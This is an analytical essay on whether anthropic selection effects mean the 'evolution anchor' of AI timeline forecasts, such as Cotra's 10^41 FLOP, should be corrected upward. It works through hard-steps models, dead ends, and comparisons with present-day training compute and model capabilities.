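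Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to need much less computation than evolution used, because natural selection is a wasteful way to search for intelligence. Much of the selection is for other things, such as success in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on designs that an engineer would abandon. In dangerous environments, animals may die before they benefit from being able to learn. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation an engineer would save by avoiding this waste, but suggested that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

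Shulman and Bostrom's calculation assumes that intelligence was not hard to evolve. They state this assumption before the calculation, and add afterwards that if engineers had to simulate vast numbers of planets, the requirements could be "many, many orders of magnitude higher still". They do not estimate how much higher. They defend the assumption with the argument described in earlier sections, that SIA supports it strongly and that, under SSA, the evidence from intelligent animals and the timing of evolutionary transitions supports it moderately.

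Bostrom used the calculation again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with the same range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, and gave an example of how large the correction might be. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10^30 of the planets where simple replicators arise, engineers who copy evolution might have to run about 10^30 simulations before one succeeds. The upper limit would then be too low by thirty orders of magnitude. He thought that careful reasoning about selection effects and evidence from convergent evolution could together remove only part of this uncertainty. The example is more a warning than an estimate. It probably overstates the problem for his own figure, because it includes luck from the first replicators onwards, while the computation he was correcting begins with neurons.

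### Cotra's estimate

As Epoch AI explained in its guide, the framework in Cotra's 2020 report treats computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and used six hypotheses to answer. The cheapest starts from the computation that a human brain performs by the age of 32, about 10^24 FLOP, and the most expensive is the evolution anchor:

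10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPS per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra counted the time since the first neurons, roughly 600 million years or 2 × 10^16 seconds, and rounded it down to 10^16 seconds. She based the number of animals and the computation each performs on nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOPS, for a total of about 10^25 FLOPS. By her estimate, the 7 billion humans alive in 2020 performed almost as much, but for most of the past there were far fewer humans or none, so she treated the average ancestor as a nematode.

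Including insects could raise this total considerably. Shulman and Bostrom counted 10^24 insect neurons, which would together perform more computation than all of Cotra's nematodes if each neuron performed more than 10 FLOPS. Cotra's estimates imply about 30 FLOPS per neuron for nematodes, based on the 302 neurons of the best-studied species, and more than 10,000 for humans. Adding insects would multiply the anchor by about 4 at the nematode rate or about 1,000 at the human rate, although the insect count is generous. Cotra said that she had not investigated the inputs thoroughly and had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

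She also considered lowering the estimate, because natural populations are as large as their habitats allow, which is probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and because survival is a noisy test of any particular ability. But she may have left things out, such as the evolution of whatever came before true neurons, or the computation needed to simulate the DNA of animals with very few neurons. She treated these considerations as cancelling out and kept the median at 10^41, with a long tail towards smaller values. In the fourth part of the report, she assumed better algorithms would gradually reduce the requirement to about 10^36 by 2100.

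Cotra's derivation makes no allowance for observer selection. The hypothesis is that engineers' methods will be "about as efficient as natural selection", and the only measure of that efficiency is the one run that is known to have succeeded. She did leave room for the possibility that 10^41 FLOP would not be enough, giving it a probability of about 10%. She thought 25% was defensible, but wrote: "I don't currently see how someone would defend a probability of 50% or more". She gave three reasons:

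- AI systems had already matched some abilities that animals evolved, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used.
- Engineers could improve on natural selection, for instance with smaller populations and clearer tests.
- A training run of 10^41 FLOP would be so far beyond anything people had tried that even experts could hardly be confident it would fail.

Observer selection mainly weakens the second reason, because improving on natural selection is little guarantee of success if natural selection would usually have failed. The other two reasons would be about as strong even if intelligence had evolved on only one planet in a million.

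Her weighting of the hypotheses also limits the effect on her forecast. She gave a probability of about 80% that a hypothesis requiring less computation than the evolution anchor, usually one based on the size of the human brain, would be right. The evolution anchor got about 10%, and the last 10% went to requirements above all six hypotheses. If luck puts the evolution anchor permanently out of reach, the 80% is unaffected and the median date hardly moves, but the chance that transformative AI is much further away, or never arrives, rises from about 10% to about 20%.

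Selection effects are therefore a greater problem for people who read the anchor as an upper limit. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky wrote that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method and still found it useful. Someone who wants a bound can accept a lot of error in the middle of the range. But the evolution anchor supplies the top of the range, and the fact that evolution produced intelligence once is much weaker support for a limit if observers would have seen a success however unlikely it was.

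### Environments, atoms and energy

Several critics argued that brains are only part of what evolution computed. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that animals evolve inside a complex environment, and a rerun of evolution would have to simulate that environment too. Jennifer Lin made the same point in a review of Cotra's report. She added that the rerun would need a way to connect brains to the environment, such as simulated bodies, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. Nobody knows how to specify such a range, so she gave no figure.

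A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom, while the researcher Ege Erdil started from the energy that reaches the Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt collected these proposals, worked out totals for two environments that Sempere had mentioned, and calculated two estimates of their own:

| Estimate | Method | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, game world | Run the hardware for the video game *Minecraft* for a billion years | Adds 5 × 10^27 to the anchor |
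| Sempere, atmosphere | Run the hardware for a global atmospheric simulation for a billion years | Adds 4 × 10^29 to the anchor |
| Meandering Moose | Allow 1 FLOPS for each atom in 10 billion people, then multiply by a million for other life and the environment | 10^60 |
| Erdil | Convert Earth's energy into computation at the physical limit, then reduce it for waste | 10^45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | Convert energy at the rate a human brain achieves | 6 × 10^40 |
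| Ahuja and Schmidt, body | Convert energy at the rate a whole human body achieves | 2 × 10^40 |

The first two rows describe a single shared world, which adds at most about four trillionths to the anchor. But no *Minecraft* server could hold 10^21 worms, and if each worm had its own copy of the game, the total would be about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The important question is whether a useful environment takes more computation per animal than the animal's brain does. Shulman and Bostrom thought it probably wouldn't, because an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning could be much simpler than nature and work better. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up on the question.

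Meandering Moose's figure depends heavily on two guesses, 1 FLOPS per atom and a factor of a million. Ahuja and Schmidt thought the first was almost certainly too low, because atoms affect each other and the computation needed to simulate them grows faster than their number. They also found the factor of a million arbitrary. The estimate assumes that nothing about the physical world can be left out of the simulation, a much stronger assumption than most people who want to build AI would accept.

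Erdil's method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. The Earth receives and radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At the temperature of deep space, that could pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. He then made four reductions:

- A factor of 100 to 1,000, because one arithmetic operation takes many erasures.
- A factor of 10,000 to 100,000, because real systems are less efficient than the limit.
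- A factor of 100 to 1,000, because evolution used only part of the energy.
- A factor of 100, because the Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than space.

Together these give 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year, or 10^43 to 10^46 over a billion years. Erdil chose 10^45 FLOP for the total, which he considered large enough to be safe.

Ahuja and Schmidt preferred to use the efficiency of real bodies, and presented their results as an upper limit even though both are below Cotra's 10^41. The results depend on how much of the Earth's energy they counted. At the efficiency of a brain that performs 10^15 FLOPS on 20 watts, the whole energy budget of a billion years would yield about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Getting 6 × 10^40 requires assuming that only about one part in three million of the energy went into processing information. That may be reasonable, since most sunlight only warms the ground and the air,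 but it means the estimate relies partly on guesswork even though the figure for sunlight is reliable. Ahuja and Schmidt did the work part-time over two months and published it as an unpolished draft.

### One published correction for luck

All these figures describe one planet's history. The only numerical correction for observer selection in Ahuja and Schmidt's review also comes from Erdil, who concluded that it should be between zero and six orders of magnitude. This would put the anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

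For the upper end, Erdil used Hanson's grabby aliens model, from which he inferred that about one civilisation arises per 10^20 planets. Multiplying the anchor by 10^20 would give 10^61 FLOP, but he used a much smaller correction because John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI (not the Shulman of the 2012 paper), had pointed out that one long computation usually achieves more than many short ones of the same total length. The next section discusses this point.

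The figure of 10^20 may be too high. Hanson and colleagues' own estimate implies one grabby civilisation per 10^14 stars, or roughly one per 10^15 planets if each star has a handful. The correction also depends on the grabby aliens model being right, and that model sets only a minimum on how often civilisations arise.

Erdil's case for not correcting for observer selection is weaker. He assumed that every ability relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years. He argued that hard steps are evenly spaced on average, so the last one would have happened around 300 million years ago, before any of those abilities appeared. But the last hard step can be very recent, and the hard-steps model doesn't limit how improbable it was. Ahuja and Schmidt nonetheless accepted that anyone who believes both the model and Erdil's assumption can ignore observer selection.

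The possibility that Earth was unlucky does not cancel out the possibility that it was lucky, so luck is a reason to raise the evolution anchor as well as to treat it as more uncertain. If intelligence depends on a single step with a constant chance of occurring, a planet waits at least ten times the average only once in about 22,000 cases, so bad luck is unlikely to have inflated the anchor by more than a small factor. Good luck could have deflated it by any amount, because on planets where intelligence evolves, very hard steps occur at the same dates as moderately hard ones.

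Octopuses and crows provide a better argument for a small correction. Cotra's sum begins with the first neurons, and complex cognition seems to have evolved several times since then. Any remaining luck would have to be in the design of the earliest nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, or in the step from something like an ape to a human.

### Later reviews of the forecast

Other reviewers mostly questioned whether the evolution anchor deserved any attention. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought that evolutionary algorithms were too inefficient to be a good guide, and reduced the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, rejected all the biological anchors because he expected new methods to make them irrelevant. The blogger Scott Alexander later explained this view by comparing the anchors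 to a forecast based on the size of ships, which would have missed the invention of rockets. Someone who agrees with Hobbhahn or Yudkowsky has little need to correct the anchor for luck, because it hardly affects their forecast.

These disputes mattered because many people relied on the report. In a survey by Sam Clarke and McCaffary, it was the second most cited source for views on AI timelines, after respondents' own reasoning ("inside view").

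Later users of the framework changed other parts of it. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, allowed for AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. By then Cotra had brought her own estimate forward to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, considers even those dates too late and attributes most of the error to underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra had relied on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, but later measurements suggest that efficiency tripled each year. John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model found that the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared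 with a forecast of 3.6-fold. With the measured rates, the model predicts human-level AI in 2030.

At those two rates, the forecast would differ from reality by a factor of about 50,000 after ten years. This is about a twentieth of the largest correction for luck that Erdil allowed, and it works in the opposite direction.

Neither the retrospective's account of what went wrong nor the objections it reviews, by Yudkowsky and others, mention observer selection. The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's figure and 10,000 times Cotra's. It also endorses the idea that all animals except nematodes contribute a negligible amount of computation, although by Cotra's numbers living humans perform about 70% as much as nematodes do.

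Neither slip affects its main conclusion, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Dropping every anchor except the one based on a human brain that plans over hours or days barely changes the forecast. Raising the evolution anchor by six orders of magnitude would also change it little, since that anchor is already far above the amount of computation at which AI is forecast to arrive.

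## Whether an improbable evolution implies an expensive search

Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in N planets where animals have nervous systems. The simplest way to correct the evolution anchor is to multiply it by N, because it takes N planets on average for intelligence to evolve once. Erdil described this correction in a forum post, *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, and feared that it could make the anchor useless, since we can infer so little about N from our existence.

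N measures how unlikely intelligence was to evolve on a planet, but the anchor is supposed to measure how much computation an engineer would need to produce it. An engineer simulating evolution can skip parts of its history, keep going after a planet would have run out of time, and save any progress. The correction factor to the anchor could therefore be anywhere from 1 to N, depending on where in evolutionary history luck was needed.

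### Luck that engineers can skip

Only luck in steps that AI builders have to repeat should raise the estimate. Shulman gives multicellular life as an example of a step that they can ignore, because they already have computers. The same reasoning applies to most of the popular candidates for hard steps:

| Possible lucky step | Would an engineer who copies evolution have to repeat it? |
|---|---|
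| Origin of life | No. A program can copy designs and vary them from the start |
| Eukaryotes | No. Electricity and computer memory replace their energy supply and large genomes |
| Sexual reproduction | No. A few lines of code can combine parts of two designs |
| First neurons | Possibly. Simple artificial neurons may leave out something important |
| Learning rules and the basic plan of the brain | Yes |
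| From apes to humans | Yes if the change was in how brains work, but probably not if it was in hands or voices |

Sexual reproduction may have been essential to our evolution, but the difficulty of evolving it need not make a computer search for intelligence harder. It speeds up natural selection by combining useful mutations from different ancestors, and Shulman and Bostrom cite the physicist David MacKay's calculations of how fast selection can work with and without it. If it was extraordinarily hard to evolve, life on most planets would have had to evolve without it, but a programmer can build it into the search from the start.

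Suppose life begins on one suitable planet in 10^12, eukaryotes evolve on one in a million of those, and human-level intelligence evolves on one in 100 of those. The odds that a suitable planet produces human-level intelligence are then 1 in 10^20, but an engineer should multiply the evolution anchor only by 100. A reply under *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* points out that all the luck could have come at an early step such as the origin of life, for which AI research already has an equivalent.

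Some of the luck may have come later. With five hard steps, the hard-steps model gives a 44% chance that at least one of the first four happened in the last 600 million years. But a step in that period might have had nothing to do with brains, and the abilities of octopuses and crows are evidence against a hard step between the first simple brains and theirs. The remaining candidates for a hard step in brain evolution are the first neurons, the brain plan that all these animals inherited, and the step from apes to humans.

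### Searching without a deadline

Hanson's five locks show how much a deadline can lengthen a search. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open, so opening all five takes about 111 hours on average if there is no time limit. Someone with only an hour succeeds in about one attempt in 10,000, so if they had to start again every hour, they would need about 10,000 hours on average. A planet has a time limit because its star eventually overheats it, but a computer simulation doesn't.

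Suppose human-level intelligence required three hard steps after the first nervous systems, each of which takes 1,000 windows on average. A window is the time from the first nervous systems to the end of the planet's habitability, about 1.6 billion years on Earth. For simplicity, assume that simulating one window takes 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's median for the evolution anchor. This is a little low because her figure covers only the time up to the present.

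The chance that all three steps happen in order within one window is

(1/1,000)³ ÷ 3! = 1 in 6 billion

An engineer could deal with these odds in several ways:

- **Replay whole planets.** The engineer simulates one window, deletes everything if intelligence hasn't evolved, and starts again. This takes 6 billion runs on average, or about 10^51 FLOP.
- **Run on past the deadline.** The engineer lets a single simulation continue until all three steps have happened. The average waits add up to 3,000 windows, or about 10^44.5 FLOP.
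- **Save each success.** The engineer runs many copies of the simulation at once. When one of them completes a step, the engineer copies it and discards the others. Each step takes 1,000 windows of computation on average, so the total is again 3,000.

These totals are illustrative arithmetic, not published estimates, and they assume that each step has a constant chance of happening per unit of simulated time. If the average waits are w₁ to wₙ windows, the number of windows an engineer must simulate is about

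replaying whole planets: n! × w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ

keeping progress: w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The table applies these formulas to several sets of steps:

| Average wait for each step (windows) | Planets per success | FLOP if replaying whole planets | FLOP if keeping progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10^44 | 10^44 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 2 million | 2 × 10^47 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 6 × 10^50 | 3 × 10^44 |
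| 10, 10 and 10 million | 6 billion | 6 × 10^50 | 10^48 |
| 6 billion | 6 billion | 6 × 10^50 | 6 × 10^50 |

Intelligence evolves equally rarely in the last three rows, but the effort required by a search that keeps its progress varies by a factor of two million. Most of the correction disappears if the difficulty is spread evenly over several steps, but all of it remains if the difficulty lies in one step. We can't tell from Earth's history which is the case, because the dates of hard steps don't depend on how hard they were.

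Running on takes the same computation as saving successes, but more time. Running on would take 3,000 windows in a row. With 1,000 copies running side by side and successes saved, each step would take about one window, so the whole search would take about three. But saving a success, unlike running on, requires the engineer to notice it, which may be difficult if the step doesn't immediately make animals more intelligent.

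Extending the search works only if completed steps are not undone. If a catastrophe wiped out all progress once per window on average, all three steps would have to happen between two catastrophes, which would take about a billion windows even on a planet that lasted forever. Shulman and Bostrom note in a footnote that, over long periods, the chance of escaping catastrophe falls exponentially, while the chance of completing n steps rises only as the nth power of time. An engineer can leave out asteroids and restore lost populations from backups, but would still have to notice when a promising lineage was dying out.

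Assuming constant rates is also a simplification. An innovation could become less likely over time if other organisms fill the niche it needs, or more likely if earlier changes make it easier to evolve, as they did for citrate use in Lenski's bacteria. Engineers may be able to raise the rates, as the change to weekly feeding did for citrate use.

#### Erdil's estimate

Erdil's correction for luck relies on this reasoning. John Schulman's point that one long computation is worth more than many short ones holds if nobody carries progress from one run to another, but an engineer who copies the successful runs can work in parallel without losing anything. Schulman's point also fails when there is only one hard step, as the first row of the table shows.

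Erdil agreed with Schulman but replied that N might have no upper limit in an infinite universe. Even if the correction grew extremely slowly with N, it could then still be arbitrarily large. He needed a limit on N, and used the odds of 1 in 10^20 per planet that he had inferred from the grabby aliens model. Under the power law of Hanson and colleagues, with ten hard steps, 100 times as much time raises the chance by a factor of 100^10, or 10^20, which makes success about as likely as not. Erdil therefore put the correction at about 100. With n hard steps, it is about

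20 ÷ n orders of magnitude

This leaves out the factor of n!. Including it raises the correction for ten equally hard steps to about 220. With three steps, the low end of Hanson's plausible range, the correction is about seven orders of magnitude, close to the upper limit of six that Ahuja and Schmidt report.

Erdil's formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, which makes the correction as small as possible for a given N and n. It also counts every hard step in the history of life, which makes the correction too large if some of those steps came before nervous systems. These errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

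### Dead ends

Extra time helps only if the missing step can still happen. In a scenario Shulman and Bostrom describe, it can't, because animals whose nervous systems can't develop into large brains fill the niches first. If nervous systems of any kind are hard to evolve, the hard-steps model still describes the planets where intelligence evolves. But if nervous systems evolve quickly and easily while good ones are rare, most planets soon get stuck with a poor one. On the few that start with a good one, evolution continues at an ordinary pace, so we can't infer their luck from the dates of evolutionary steps or from the abilities of octopuses and crows.

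This is a try-once step, in the language of Hanson's *Try-try or try-once Great Filter?* (2020). Suppose that one early design in a million is good. Running a simulation that began with a poor design for another 3,000 windows achieves nothing, so the engineer needs about a million fresh starts. What these cost depends on how soon the engineer can recognise a failure:

total FLOP ≈ starts needed × FLOP to recognise a dead end + FLOP for one full run

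| When the engineer can recognise a dead end | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Only at the end of a full run | 10^47 |
| After 1% of a run | 10^45 |
| After a millionth of a run | 2 × 10^41 |

If the engineer can recognize a dead end only after following it to the end, the full multiplier of N applies. If the engineer can recognize it early, for example by checking whether a nervous system keeps improving as it gains neurons, the correction is close to zero. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, because nobody knows what made our ancestors' nervous systems easy to extend, or whether they were unusual.

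Dead ends are worse when combined with hard steps, because a stuck population looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose only one start in 1,000 is good, and a good start still needs three hard steps with an average wait of 1,000 windows each. Even an engineer who abandons each population after a sensible time would have to simulate about 5 million windows, or 5 × 10^47 FLOP. If the engineer could recognize dead ends from the start, 3 × 10^44 FLOP would be enough.

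It is uncertain whether evolution gets stuck permanently. The Overcoming Bias blog post *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?* describes the standard picture, in which evolution climbs a landscape of possible genotypes by moving only to fitter neighbours. It stops when every neighbour is less fit, even if a higher peak lies across a valley. Random changes might carry a population across a narrow, shallow valley but not a wide, deep one. Programmers who use computer search face the same problem.

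The biologist Andreas Wagner has argued that populations get stuck at evolutionary dead ends less often than this picture suggests. Many different genotypes produce the same metabolism, so a population can drift among them without losing fitness until mutation can produce a better one. If brain designs are connected in the same way, permanent dead ends should be rare, but Wagner's best evidence concerns metabolism and molecules rather than brains.

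Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could get stuck too, though they are better than evolution at changing their approach. Researchers who put nearly all their effort into whichever kind of system is currently ahead may neglect one that would eventually do better, much as the first nervous system can crowd out its rivals. But researchers can return to the neglected design later, whereas a better nervous system may never evolve on a planet whose niches are already full.

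### Engineers who do not copy evolution

Most AI researchers don't try to rerun evolution, so the relevant premise for them is that if human intelligence was not hard to evolve, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build. If intelligence was extremely hard to evolve, AI might still be easy to build, but evolution would not be a reason to think so.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". That conclusion concerns whether intelligence was hard to evolve, and does not address whether engineers would find it easy to build if it was not hard to evolve.

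How far evolution's difficulty in producing intelligence applies to engineers depends on its cause. Intelligence might be rare because it seldom improves reproductive success. Shulman and Bostrom note that a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, and that these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. If this is why few lineages evolve large brains, it is little obstacle for engineers, because they can reward intelligence directly and supply the extra energy.

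Alternatively, intelligence might be rare because workable designs are rare among the possible ones, as in Hard Intelligence. Engineers also have to search those possible designs.

#### Foresight and better tests

Engineers can plan, use theories and make large changes all at once, which is how people achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, Shulman's examples. These successes are encouraging but don't show that AI will be similar, because nobody has a theory of intelligence that is as reliable at predicting which designs will work as physics is for reactors.

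Engineers can also learn more from each trial. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that evolution, unlike AI training, is a search over learning processes. Each learner starts from scratch and learns for billions of steps, after which evolution makes a single adjustment and discards the learner. A human brain performs an enormous amount of computation over a lifetime, yet natural selection uses little information from it beyond how many children the person has. In ordinary AI training, each step changes the system itself, and the next step builds on the result.

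Pope was arguing against the idea that AI would make a sudden leap in ability as humans did, not about luck, but his comparison does suggest that engineers can search far more efficiently than evolution. Better tests might also make the search more efficient. If a one-hour test could measure a person's intelligence as well as 30 years of life does, each trial would be about 260,000 times shorter. That would more than offset a 3,000-fold correction for three hard steps.

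Reducing the resources each trial needs helps less if workable designs are extremely rare. Most training methods work by small improvements, so they also need a path on which each step is better than the last. Whether such a path exists depends on which changes the method can make. A design that no single mutation could reach might be easy to reach by adjusting billions of connections slightly, or by combining two ideas from different fields. Evolution's failure to find such a path is therefore only weak evidence that engineers won't find one.

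#### If workable designs are rare

Suppose that a fraction f of all possible designs would be intelligent and that nothing about the other designs helps to locate the intelligent ones. Any method of search then needs about 1/f trials, whether it uses mutation, training or human ingenuity. If f is one in a million, the search is easy, even if the number of possible designs is enormous. If f is 1 in 10^1000, the search is hopeless, since the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the whole observable universe could have performed no more than about 10^120 operations in its history.

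With clues, the same search could be short. If each test ruled out half of the remaining designs, finding one design among 10^1000 would take about 3,300 tests. As with hard steps, the tests needed for each stage add up instead of multiplying when the searcher can keep partial progress. Hard Intelligence therefore suggests a long search for engineers only if workable designs are rare and there are no clues to finding them.

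According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin proposed a way to estimate the difficulty of evolving intelligence without relying on evolution's success. She suggested defining the range of brain designs evolution could explore, then working out how much computation various search methods would need to find an intelligent one. Trying every design in turn would give an upper limit. This would avoid the selection effect because it doesn't assume that one planet's worth of search is normally enough. But nobody knows how to specify that range, partly, Lin said, because the brain has a complicated mixture of forward and backward connections. Unless someone also knows roughly what fraction of the designs would work, the upper limit will be far too high to be useful.

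Engineers have a large advantage over evolution because working examples of intelligence already exist. Even if it took 10^1000 planets for evolution to find the first workable design, copying it doesn't require the same luck. Neuroscientists can study the brains of humans and other animals, and Shulman and Bostrom mention close simulation of a human brain as one possible route to human-level AI. A looser kind of copying is to train a system to imitate what people say and do. The important quantity for these approaches is the amount of computation a human brain performs, which doesn't depend on how many planets failed to evolve intelligence.

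Copying human intelligence might not work. Nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail to simulate it, and a system that imitates human behaviour might not reproduce everything that makes the behaviour intelligent. But if evolution was extremely lucky, copying becomes much more attractive than any method that has to find a design from scratch.

### From beliefs to a range of corrections

Someone who wants to use the evolution anchor can turn their beliefs about luck into a range of corrections by estimating three things:

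1. The probability that our ancestors had any luck, after the first nervous systems, that engineers would have to repeat.
2. How extreme that luck might have been.
3. Whether engineers could keep progress after each step and recognise dead ends early.

Suppose someone who accepts SSA, with intelligent beings as the reference class, has these beliefs:

- There is a 60% chance that no such luck was involved. The correction is then 1.
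- There is a 25% chance of one hard step and a 5% chance of two. The correction is the sum of the average waits, since engineers can keep progress.
- There is a 10% chance of a dead end that engineers can recognise only at the end of a full run. The correction is the number of starts needed.

For each hard step, they use a log-uniform prior for the average wait, from 1 to 10^10 windows. The top of this range is close to the upper bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used. They use the same range for the number of starts needed to avoid a dead end. The result is:

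| Correction | Probability that it is larger | Anchor after this correction (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 10^42 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 10^44 |
| 1 million | 17% | 10^47 |
| 1 billion | 4% | 10^50 |

The median correction is 1, but the average is almost 200 million because a few extreme cases dominate it. The average also depends heavily on the prior's upper limit. Raising that limit from 10^10 to 10^12 would make the average more than 80 times higher, but would increase the chance of a correction above 1,000 only from 29% to 31%. The range of possible corrections is therefore much more informative than any single multiplier.

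Under SIA, the same beliefs make large corrections extremely unlikely. If intelligence was nearly certain to evolve whenever luck wasn't needed, the chance of a correction above 1,000 falls from 29% to about 1 in 40,000.

Under SSA, the result depends mostly on the first estimate. Someone who is 90% sure that evolution needed no luck after the first nervous systems, and who divides the remaining 10% in the same proportions, gets a 7% chance of a correction above 1,000. If they expect engineers' better methods to need 1,000 times less computation than natural selection did, they get a 7% chance that the correction for evolution's luck outweighs this reduction.

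## Evidence from AI systems built so far

We would still exist if engineers had tried for decades to build AI and failed, so their results are ordinary evidence under both SSA and SIA. A selection effect would arise only if capable AI tended to destroy the civilisations that built it. Surviving observers would then mostly see AI that was still limited, so our record of AI progress would understate what engineers can do.

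### Computation used so far

Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is based largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. The table's other rows come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which goes up to about mid-2025. The last column compares each model with Cotra's median for the evolution anchor.

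| Model | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Quality of the estimate | Times larger 10^41 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | 5 × 10^15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | 2 × 10^15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 7 × 10^14 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | 2 × 10^14 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Quite uncertain | 2 × 10^14 |

Developers have probably trained larger models since. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that trend would put the largest training run of late 2026 at around 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Informal estimates for the leading models of 2026 are nearer 10^27. Both figures are still 13 or 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

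Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's carbon emissions implies that training used about 310 million kilowatt-hours. At the same efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take about 2 × 10^29 joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in tens of thousands of years.

Cotra's anchor assumes the methods of 2020, and engineers now get more out of each operation, which narrows the gap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which leaves a gap of 12 orders of magnitude.

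The published figures also leave out most of the engineers' search. According to Epoch AI, "training compute" usually means the final run that produces a model, which excludes the many experiments developers run before it. Epoch AI has found that final runs account for a minority of research computing at the companies it examined. The evolution anchor includes every failed lineage, so a fair comparison would count the experiments too.

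Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs roughly 10^15 FLOPS. A hundred such data centres running at full capacity for a year would perform about 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Even if all of that went to experiments, and we also allow for efficiency tripling every year for six years, the total would be nearly eight orders of magnitude below 10^41 FLOP.

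### What the strongest systems can do

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) collects the companies' own test results. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, when it could use tools, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists.

Independent tests of longer tasks are more informative than exam scores. In one test, described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. Epoch AI believes this would take a human engineer weeks. AI has also begun to contribute to research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

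OpenAI tracks its models with log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next fragment of text rose from about 37% to over 45%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

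The abilities of AI systems remain uneven. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but they judged it bad at software engineering. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wants. Epoch AI warns that the tasks in benchmarks of "economic value" are too self-contained to show that AI could fully automate a job.

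People disagree about whether this amounts to general intelligence, partly because they mean different things by it. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world for a system trained mainly on text to reach human level. In 2019 François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By that standard, a high score achieved with an enormous amount of training data is weak evidence of intelligence.

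### The objection from inherited knowledge

Chollet's standard leads to a stronger objection to comparing the resources used by evolution and by AI development. Language models start with a large share of what people have ever written down, whereas evolution had no example of intelligence to copy. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

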